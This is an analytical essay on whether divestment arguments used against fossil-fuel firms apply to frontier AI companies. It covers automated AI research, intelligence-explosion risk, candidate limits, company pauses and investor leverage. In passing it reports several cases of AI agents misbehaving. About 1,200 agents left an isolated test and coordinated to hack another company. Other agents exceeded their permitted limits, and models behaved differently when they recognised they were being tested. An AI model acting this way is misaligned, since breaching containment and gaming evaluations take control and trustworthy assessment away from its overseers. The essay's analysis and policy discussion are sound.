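OpenAI has set the clearest target, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first gave that date in October 2025, when he also promised a "research intern" by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built one. The company uses agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by themselves, for example by writing and running code. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which the agents succeeded.

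Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star". The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". The most extreme form of automated research is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same. OpenAI tracks its progress towards this, but says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue and that its automated researcher should work under human supervision.

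Anthropic mostly publishes forecasts instead of targets. Two of its staff wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. They thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the development and people choose its direction. In their view, full recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

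Anthropic and OpenAI are already handing more of their work to AI, according to the latest figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). By November 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday in November, up from 3.1 in mid-August. These figures measure activity better than progress. As eWeek points out, the agent workdays show how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

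Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", and promised a personal version for everyone. He gave no date and no way to tell when Meta had succeeded. Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, have studied the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which is a research paper, not a company plan.

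Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, write that the companies expect to run AI research with no humans involved by 2027 or 2028. That goes further than OpenAI's target, which keeps people in charge. But even people in charge may check very little of the work themselves. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors screen about 50 to 100 million records of agents' work and flag roughly 100,000, of which staff read about 50. Most of the unread records are presumably harmless, but staff rely on other AI systems to determine that.

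### How automated research could lead to a catastrophe

In September 2026, 22 researchers described the danger in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

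An intelligence explosion, as they use the term, would compress years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would do research that makes AI software more efficient, and the same computers could then run more and better AI researchers. Whether this process speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

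- If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress stays steady.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

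Limits on computing power and training time might well also hold back an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an explosion if the necessary experiments grow as fast as the largest models, but nobody knows whether they do. Training a large model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, found that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth can still be faster than exponential without being that extreme.

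An explosion might bring medical cures forward by decades. But people could lose the expertise and opportunity to notice faults in systems that AI had built, and a system with harmful aims could pass those aims on to its successors. Chan and colleagues say that, at the extreme, the result could be the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, though they don't give a probability.

### How far do experts disagree?

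Other people's probability estimates differ greatly. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports individual estimates from Hinton and from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.

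| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
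| Hinton | After leaving Google in 2023 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 10–20% |

The rows describe different outcomes and periods, so they can't be averaged. The people who gave the figures also aren't a representative sample of any group. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and Hubinger gave his figure on social media while supporting a colleague who had just resigned in alarm.

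Small changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers how likely the same terrible outcome was to result from people being unable to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for the outcome from any AI-related cause. The outcome can't be more likely from one of those causes than from all of them together, so at least some of these numbers are loose impressions.

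In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to examine each other's reasons for eight weeks. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. The worried group's median probability for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The 2022 and 2023 figures are also old. Since then, agents have gone from almost nothing to doing much of the work inside the leading companies. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is a good reason to discount their forecasts of how fast AI will progress, but a weaker reason to discount their forecast of extinction, because a system can excel at mathematics without having the goal or the ability to kill anyone.

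Some experts have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who long expected AI to develop gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In February, the more measured *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led and some 30 governments backed, described AI systems as not yet able to escape human control for good, but improving at some of the relevant skills.

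In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues treat this as an early example of AI acting outside its intended limits. The incident shows that companies can fail to contain their agents, but they regained control, so it is weaker evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

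### Why sceptics think the danger is exaggerated

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. They expect the change to take that long because firms have to reorganise around a new technology, regulators have to approve it and people have to learn to trust it. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. A very capable system gets power only if people give it access to money, machinery or other computers, and people can refuse. On this view, companies can keep AI under control without getting its aims exactly right. They can restrict what it may do, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, as engineers do with other dangerous equipment.

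Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody should base policy on probabilities of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgement. The inconsistent answers to the AI Impacts survey support this argument. But an unreliable estimate of 10% doesn't mean that the true figure is close to zero, and the sceptics' low estimates are just as unsupported.

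Their argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and courts, and even Anthropic accepts that such bottlenecks would set the pace at which most people feel the effects. It is less convincing inside an AI company, which can use its own products without anyone else's permission. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code went from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. On control, they are right that people decide how much access to give AI, but competing companies have a strong incentive to give it more, and staff who wait to check everything will slow the work down.

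In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, other sceptics (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argue that the picture of a single machine racing ahead of humanity is almost certainly wrong. They say that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that if AI develops as earlier major evolutionary transitions did, it will consist of many systems closely entangled with human society. They may be right about the form AI will take, but many systems can also be hard to control, as the agents at OpenAI were.

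Another complaint is that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco bosses who agreed in 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the opposite by emphasising enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it. He notes that several executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. Within months, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising its voluntary rules.

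This is a plausible account of what executives gain from the warnings. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June warning while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and a company whose product might transform the world sounds like a good investment. Investors should therefore be careful with companies' admissions, because an AI company that calls its product dangerous may also be advertising it. By contrast, the private predictions of warming by Exxon's scientists could only hurt the company.

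But Kayser-Bril doesn't show that the danger is unreal, and he offers the diversion as a likely motive without direct evidence. His account also doesn't explain why Hinton left Google to speak freely, or why academics who own no AI shares have the same worries. If Kayser-Bril is right, an investor could still object to AI companies, but for the harm they already do, as campaigners objected to tobacco.

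### What makes the carbon budget work?

For fossil fuels, critics can skip much of this argument about probabilities because the carbon budget has already turned it into a number. It can do so because of four features:

1. **The quantity adds up.** A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whichever company's fuel it came from.
2. **Scientists have measured how the quantity relates to harm.** Every 1,000 gigatonnes adds about 0.45°C.
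3. **Governments have adopted a limit.** They agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C.
4. **The plans can be summed and compared with the limit.** Producer countries plan 77% more fossil fuel in 2030 than would be consistent with 2°C.

Someone still has to choose how much risk to accept, but anyone can then use the measured link between carbon and warming to convert that choice into a limit in tonnes and check the industry's plans against it. People have proposed several possible equivalents for AI.

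### Could training compute be the budget?

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, looks the most like carbon because it is a physical quantity that outsiders can estimate and add up. More of it also tends to produce more capable models, fairly predictably. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it more than triples each year.

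But compute has no stable relation to harm, because better software lets a company train an equally capable model with less of it. Suppose a government capped the compute used to train any model, and software improvements halved the compute needed for any given ability each year. After three years, a model within the cap could be as capable as one that would have needed eight times as much compute when the government set the cap. A limit on carbon dioxide would weaken in the same way if each tonne warmed the planet twice as much as a tonne emitted the year before. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe would come from software alone, so it could happen without more hardware.

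Total compute may also be the wrong measure of danger from AI. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon emitted, but the danger from AI may depend on the most capable single system. Ten companies that each train a modest model can use as much compute as one company that trains a giant model, but the giant model is probably more dangerous. Total compute also includes harmless uses, such as weather forecasting.

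The European Union and California both have laws that set thresholds for training compute, but neither law forbids developers from exceeding them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. Developers that exceed either threshold take on extra duties, such as assessing or reporting risks.

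### Could red lines or thresholds do the job?

A capability threshold concerns what a system can do, so it should be more closely related to the harm. In their safety policies, companies describe dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and say what safeguards they will require if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each company chooses its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether its models have reached them.

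International red lines would apply the same prohibitions to everyone. In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and its partners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The campaign gave examples without endorsing any particular one:

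- Nobody may let an AI system launch nuclear weapons.
- Nobody may develop AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.
- Nobody may develop AI that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

A red line is easier to apply to a single company than a carbon budget is. The world can burn some oil safely, so campaigners have to explain how to divide the budget before they can accuse a company of exceeding its share. If a red line bars every company from building a certain kind of system, any company that plans to build one is at fault, whatever its competitors do.

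It is hard to define what is prohibited. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher would probably not cross the line on self-improvement, since people at the company would have authorised the work. One reader of the call asked whether a human who approves an AI system's decisions without scrutiny would satisfy it. If so, the line would prevent almost nothing. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much human judgement is enough. Governments also have to agree on a limit, and in September 2026 Chan and colleagues were still suggesting that policymakers consider limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow.

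### Could governments set a maximum probability of catastrophe?

A government might require the whole industry to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe this century below 1%. In a loose precedent, Arthur Compton, a leader of the project to build the first atomic bomb, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe could be divided among companies like a carbon budget, because small probabilities roughly add up. If five companies were each allowed a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and those risks were independent, the combined chance would be just under 1%. This kind of limit also reflects most directly what people care about.

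But no one can measure whether a company complies. The industry would be well within a 1% limit by the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction, but at three times the limit by the estimate of the AI experts in the same tournament. Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air, while AI researchers have no equation that turns a company's plans into a probability. Even if we agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, we couldn't convert it into a measurable limit the way a carbon budget converts a tolerated risk into tonnes.

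| Candidate | Adds up across firms? | Measured relation to harm? | Limit adopted by governments? | Can plans be compared with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | No, because software keeps improving | No, only lines that trigger duties | Partly, from spending and data centres |
| Capability thresholds | No | No, companies rely on tests and judgement | No, companies set their own | One company at a time |
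| Red lines | No, but they don't need to | No | Not for building advanced AI | Yes, once someone defines them precisely |
| Tolerated probability | Roughly | No | No | No |

None of the candidates has all four features, and none has a measured relation to harm. The missing measurement is the most important gap, because governments could adopt a limit next year but can't produce the measurement by passing a law.

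### What happens when a company crosses its own threshold?

Of these limits, companies have tested only capability thresholds in practice. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called Critical. The red lines campaign quotes the policy's instruction to "halt further development" when cyber abilities are at that level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber abilities, and moved it into more secure research environments. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

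The threshold did not stop OpenAI from developing or selling the model. The company did keep the most dangerous abilities from most users, so a defender of the policy can fairly say that it worked. The threshold was like a rule that a power station must fit filters to its chimney, whereas a carbon budget limits the station's total emissions.

OpenAI also reported that in the week after it restricted Astra, the number of processors working on models of that class fell by 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction mostly moved the research to other models, much as customers who can't buy Shell's petrol will buy another company's.

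Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a ceiling. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's reasoning is understandable, because a pause by one company would change who is ahead without making the others stop. But a ceiling that holds only when competitors are far behind does little to limit the industry, and an investor who relied on the old pledge is in the same position as one who relied on BP's promise to cut its oil output.

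### Could safety research work like carbon capture?

Oil companies say that capturing carbon dioxide would let people burn more fuel within the same limit. AI companies could similarly argue that the level of capability that is too dangerous isn't fixed, because safety research can make a given level safe. For example, driving a car at 150 km/h is safer with modern brakes than it would have been with the brakes of 1900.

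OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives one small example of this. It describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group. The model could still work for long periods, but the company judged it safe enough to use.

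Safety research also has an advantage over carbon capture. The machinery to capture the millionth tonne costs nearly as much as the machinery for the first, but every company might be able to use a good method for controlling AI at little extra cost. AI could also help find such a method. An Anthropic experiment tested whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, measuring how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance each method recovered. Two people recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

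However, the agents' result on small models did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

It is also much harder to tell whether safety research has succeeded than whether a plant has stored carbon dioxide, which an engineer can weigh. AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to have bad aims. A company could therefore sincerely but wrongly believe it had made a model safe.

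OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly because it could help solve alignment, which means building a powerful system first and then using it to learn how to control such systems. Oil companies that count on future carbon removal make a similar bet, but carbon removal machines don't become more dangerous as they improve. An AI researcher would have to be trustworthy before anyone could rely on its safety research. The plan could still work if each generation of AI is safe enough to help with the next, but OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep up at every step.

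### The charge that remains without a budget

Critics of AI companies can't say that the industry's plans exceed an agreed limit by 77%, or by any other figure. They can make the weaker claim that a company plans to build something it admits it cannot yet control.

OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, with systems that stay aligned. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree". According to Lichtenberg, Hubinger says that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

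The companies' best answer is that they don't have to know how to make a system safe before they start developing it. Drug companies develop medicines before knowing whether the drugs are safe, and people accept this as long as the companies test them before selling them. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. Its plan is to build an automated researcher that people can control, so carrying out the plan as stated would not cause a catastrophe. The harm these critics fear would come from making AI capable but failing to make it controllable. This is an important difference from the oil industry, whose fuel warms the planet even when customers burn it as intended.

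The comparison with medicines has a weakness, though. An untested drug is harmless in a locked laboratory, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-release test. If a system can do damage while it is being tested, a promise to test it before release isn't enough. The company would also need to show that it can build and test the system safely.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki also defends building smarter models quickly, arguing that people will need powerful AI to protect them from other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument is about benefits, so it bears on whether the risk is justified, but it doesn't show that the risk is under control.

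The weaker charge also depends on what companies choose to say. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their doubts, but another company could build the same systems without admitting any. Investors who sold only because of such admissions would punish honesty and give every company a reason to keep quiet. They should instead ask each company for evidence that it can control what it plans to build, and count a failure to provide it against the company. This test is fairer, but investors would have to judge for themselves how much evidence is enough, whereas with fossil fuels they can largely rely on a number, the carbon budget.

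## Does the argument hold against AI companies?

The fossil fuel argument holds only partly against frontier AI companies, and how far depends on what critics accuse them of. Some critics object to anyone building ever more capable AI systems, and to satisfy them a company would have to stop building. Others object only to companies building these systems without adequate safeguards. In that case, the company would have to wait until it could show that its next system was safe, and an investor could keep shares in the company in the meantime.

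| Premise | Charge: building more capable AI at all | Charge: building it without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Going beyond the limit gravely harms people | Needs rewording: building exposes people to a disputed risk | Needs rewording: building exposes people to a risk the company could reduce |
| 2. The plans exceed the limit | Fails, because there is no agreed limit | Needs rewording: the company can't yet show that it could control what it plans to build |
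| 3. The companies know this and cannot or will not change | Mostly holds | Holds in part, because the record is mixed |
| 4. The benefits do not justify the harm | Unproven | Holds for a short delay that makes AI safer |
| 5. Investors ought not to own, fund or profit from the plan | Only as strong as premises 1 to 4 | Holds for new money if premises 1 to 4 hold |

### A risk in place of a limit

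Climate campaigners can point to deaths that heatwaves have already caused. Nobody has yet died because people permanently lost control of an AI system, so the first premise has to be about risk, and critics have to describe a credible way the harm could happen. Automated AI research is one such way, although estimates of how likely the harm is still differ by a factor of more than 100.

The premise is stronger for AI than for oil in one respect. The AI catastrophe critics fear could happen within a decade or two and would kill people alive now, so critics don't have to solve the non-identity problem first.

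The second premise fails as it stands, because governments have set no limit for AI companies to exceed. But the lack of a limit also leaves AI companies without an excuse that oil companies have, which is that their own fuel would fit within the carbon budget. One AI system that people could not control might be enough for a catastrophe, so critics can ask each company for evidence that it could control what it plans to build, without first working out the company's share of a limit.

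That supports the charge about safeguards much more than the charge against building at all. Someone who opposes every more capable system has to explain why the next model goes too far when the last one did not. They can reply that nobody knows where the danger begins, but that uncertainty is a good reason to go slowly and test each model, and a weaker reason to stop permanently.

### Does it help that the companies admit the danger?

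Exxon publicly cast doubt on a danger its own scientists had predicted, whereas AI companies often warn of the danger themselves. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The first, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that the company's models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again.

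This openness spares the AI companies one charge made against the oil industry, that it paid to confuse the public and so delayed regulation. But it also establishes the first half of the third premise, since a company that has publicly described a danger can't claim not to know about it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions an unproven allegation, made by advocacy groups in a lawsuit, that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

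I think a company that admits the danger is more honest but no less responsible for it. Suppose a driver warns his passengers that the brakes may fail and then drives past a school. He has been fair to the passengers, who could have got out, but not to the children. A company that describes the danger in its prospectus is warning investors, who can refuse the shares and expect to profit if they buy them, but other people face the same danger and can't refuse it. A prospectus is also weak evidence of honesty, because US regulators require companies to disclose their risks before going public (Fortune, 2026).

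The best defense of the companies is that their warnings let other people act. A government can regulate a danger sooner if the industry describes it rather than denies it, and investors can read about how a model misbehaved. This is a reason to prefer an open company to a secretive one, but it doesn't show that the open company should go ahead with developing AI.

### When one company does both the risky work and the safety work

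An investor who sells Exxon shares can put the money into a wind farm, but AI has no such clear alternative, because the companies that build the most capable systems also do much of the research on making them safe. Kemp and colleagues saw this as the main obstacle to an investor campaign. They argued that campaigns work best with a clear villain, a better alternative to invest in, good organisation, and investors who have leverage. They rated climate change "high" for its villain, alternatives and investor leverage, and advanced AI "mixed" for the first two and "medium" for leverage. In 2024 they knew of no investor campaign on advanced AI.

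These ratings are the team's own judgements of whether a campaign would work, not whether it would be right. Kemp and colleagues are much firmer that it is wrong to fund or profit from endangering future generations, whatever the source of the danger. But they advised investors to start by talking to AI companies, because AI can be used for good or bad and it was too early to tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Investors and companies would agree on guidelines, such as disclosing contracts in sensitive areas and discussing dangerous uses at board meetings. Investors would then put pressure on companies that refused to sign or broke the guidelines.

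A defender of the companies could also argue that selling their shares takes money away from safety research. But new money mostly pays for computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some of those computers will run safety experiments, but an investor who mainly wants to fund safety research could give the money to independent researchers.

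The other reply comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2026 he urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, which implies he thinks it has fallen behind. If so, a company can't defend its plans just by saying that it does both kinds of work. Independent researchers may not have full access to the newest models, so some safety work may only be possible inside the companies. This is a better argument for continuing to fund those research teams than for funding everything else the companies do.

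### Are the companies able and willing to slow down?

Divestment makes most sense when a company is unable or unwilling to change. An AI company could in principle stop building more capable models and keep selling the ones it has, much as an oil company could stop exploring and let its wells run down. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from models it had already built.

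Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, and at that rate it would take 13 years to earn the $895 billion it has committed to spend. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Some of the growth could come from selling existing models to more customers, but customers would probably leave if competitors had better ones. One test for an oil company was what future its profits depend on, and by that test Anthropic has bet heavily on more capable AI.

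Whether the companies are willing to slow down is harder to judge, because in 2026 they did so several times:

- In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
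- In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.
- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The companies acted after a series of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. Their own staff were also asking for a slower pace. Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down.

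Senior figures then took up the idea. In early September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki supported both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for every company, Fortune reported. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage Moran quotes, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed.

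The companies' later actions were less impressive. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators may find problems that the staff have missed, but a company can let them in without slowing development.

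When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei made a broader promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that people could control them. He said it would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise came nine months after the company dropped its written pledge to pause. It includes no threshold or outside judge, so an investor would struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken it.

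Still, this is a better record than BP's. OpenAI gave up a product that it could have sold. The pauses count against the charge that these companies ignore safety when it costs them money, although each company decided for itself when it had done enough. The pauses don't address the objection to building more capable models at all, because they delayed that work by weeks and no company has said that it will stop.

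Kemp and colleagues would judge a company's willingness by where it puts new money. For an AI company, that could mean the share of its computing and research budget spent on safety, and whether that share rises as its models improve. Investors should ask for those figures, because spending is harder to reverse quietly than a promise in a speech.

### Would a less careful company take its place?

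The companies' most important defence is that if a careful developer stops, a careless one will build the same thing. Shell used a similar argument about petrol, but the defence is stronger for AI. A litre of petrol warms the planet equally whoever sells it, whereas the danger from AI grows if a careless company replaces a careful one.

Whether a careful company does good by staying in the race depends on how the race affects both it and a careless rival. Suppose the careful company would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built a very powerful system first, and the careless company would have a 10% chance. If the careful company drops out, the careless one gets there first and the chance is 10%. If the careful company stays and has an even chance of winning, the overall chance is 6%, so staying does some good.

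Now suppose that racing makes both companies cut their testing short, which raises the figures to 5% and 15%. The overall chance is then 10%, and the careful company has not reduced the risk by staying. If racing made the companies any more reckless than that, its staying would increase the risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a company has to consider how its presence affects its competitors, as well as whether it is more careful than they are.

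Every AI company can also defend itself by claiming to be more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. An investor who accepts this defence has a reason to own the company with the best safeguards, but not the others. The defence therefore gives little support to investing in an index fund that holds all of them.

The defence also cannot excuse building without adequate safeguards. A company that drops a safeguard to keep up with its competitors has given up part of what was supposed to make it the better winner. This is a problem for anyone who defends Anthropic's decision not to pause unless it has a significant lead, since a careful company's safeguards matter most in a close race.

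The defence works best as an argument for rules that bind everyone, as Pachocki suggested, because a company that slows down under such rules does not fall behind its competitors. An investor could therefore ask a company that uses this defence whether it is lobbying for or against those rules.

### Do people need more capable AI?

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, hopes AI will speed up medical research. If he is right, people will die because of any delay. The economic gains may also be large. In its prospectus, Anthropic cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will add a total of $22.5 trillion to the world economy by the end of 2031, and suggests that this is too low. If the forecast covers six years, the gain comes to about 3% of world output over that period. The forecast is for AI in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends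 on systems that nobody has built yet.

A rough calculation shows how much the two charges differ in strength. Suppose more capable AI would save 6 million lives a year, about a tenth of all deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

| What the companies do | Lives lost by waiting | Fall in the chance of catastrophe that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one year | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
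| Wait two years | 12 million | 0.15 percentage points |
| Stop for 50 years | 300 million | 3.75 percentage points |

The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. If that were right, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed one-fortieth of the danger, but a 50-year stop would lead to more deaths than it prevented even if it eliminated the danger. At 10%, a 50-year stop could also be worthwhile. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, a year's delay would have to remove a fifth of the danger, which is a lot to expect from one year of research.

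The calculation leaves out people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and counting them would favour caution. It also leaves out every benefit of AI except saved lives, and counting the others would favour building. Even so, the fourth premise is much easier to defend against a company that won't wait for better safeguards than against one that won't stop building. The premise also requires the delay to make AI safer. If companies spent the year waiting for each other, or if developers elsewhere used it to catch up, people would have died because of the delay without AI becoming any safer.

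People who worry about AI also disagree about whether it has a substitute. Some argue that investors could turn away from fossil fuels only because solar power and batteries had become cheap. They think nothing can replace AI, so refusing to invest will achieve little unless governments act. Others reply that firms use AI in place of specialised software, recruitment staff or junior employees who review documents, and could go back to those.

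Both sides are comparing AI with no AI, which is the wrong comparison for either charge. A critic who wants companies to stop at today's level would still let a hospital use its existing software. The alternative to a more capable general system is the systems people already have, plus narrower ones for particular jobs. A program that designs drugs doesn't have to be able to run an AI laboratory. Similarly, a hospital needs diesel, but not diesel from a new Arctic field. The argument is less certain for AI, though, because engineers can measure how much energy a solar panel supplies, while nobody yet knows how many of the hoped-for cures narrow systems could deliver.

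### Why investors may matter more to AI companies

An investor who buys existing oil shares gives the oil company no money. If our university had bought $1 million of shares in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, about $975,000 would have gone to Anthropic, because 956 million of the 980 million shares sold were new. The sale, on 18 November at $83 a share, raised a record $81.3 billion, of which Hindustan Times expected Anthropic to receive about $79.4 billion.

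This makes the funding part of the fifth premise far stronger than it is for most oil shares. Kemp and colleagues say that investors have the most influence when a company is raising new money, such as at an IPO. Each dollar of the share price brought Anthropic $956 million. If enough investors had stayed away to lower the price from $83 to $78, the top of the $70 to $78 range the company first expected, Anthropic would have received $4.8 billion less.

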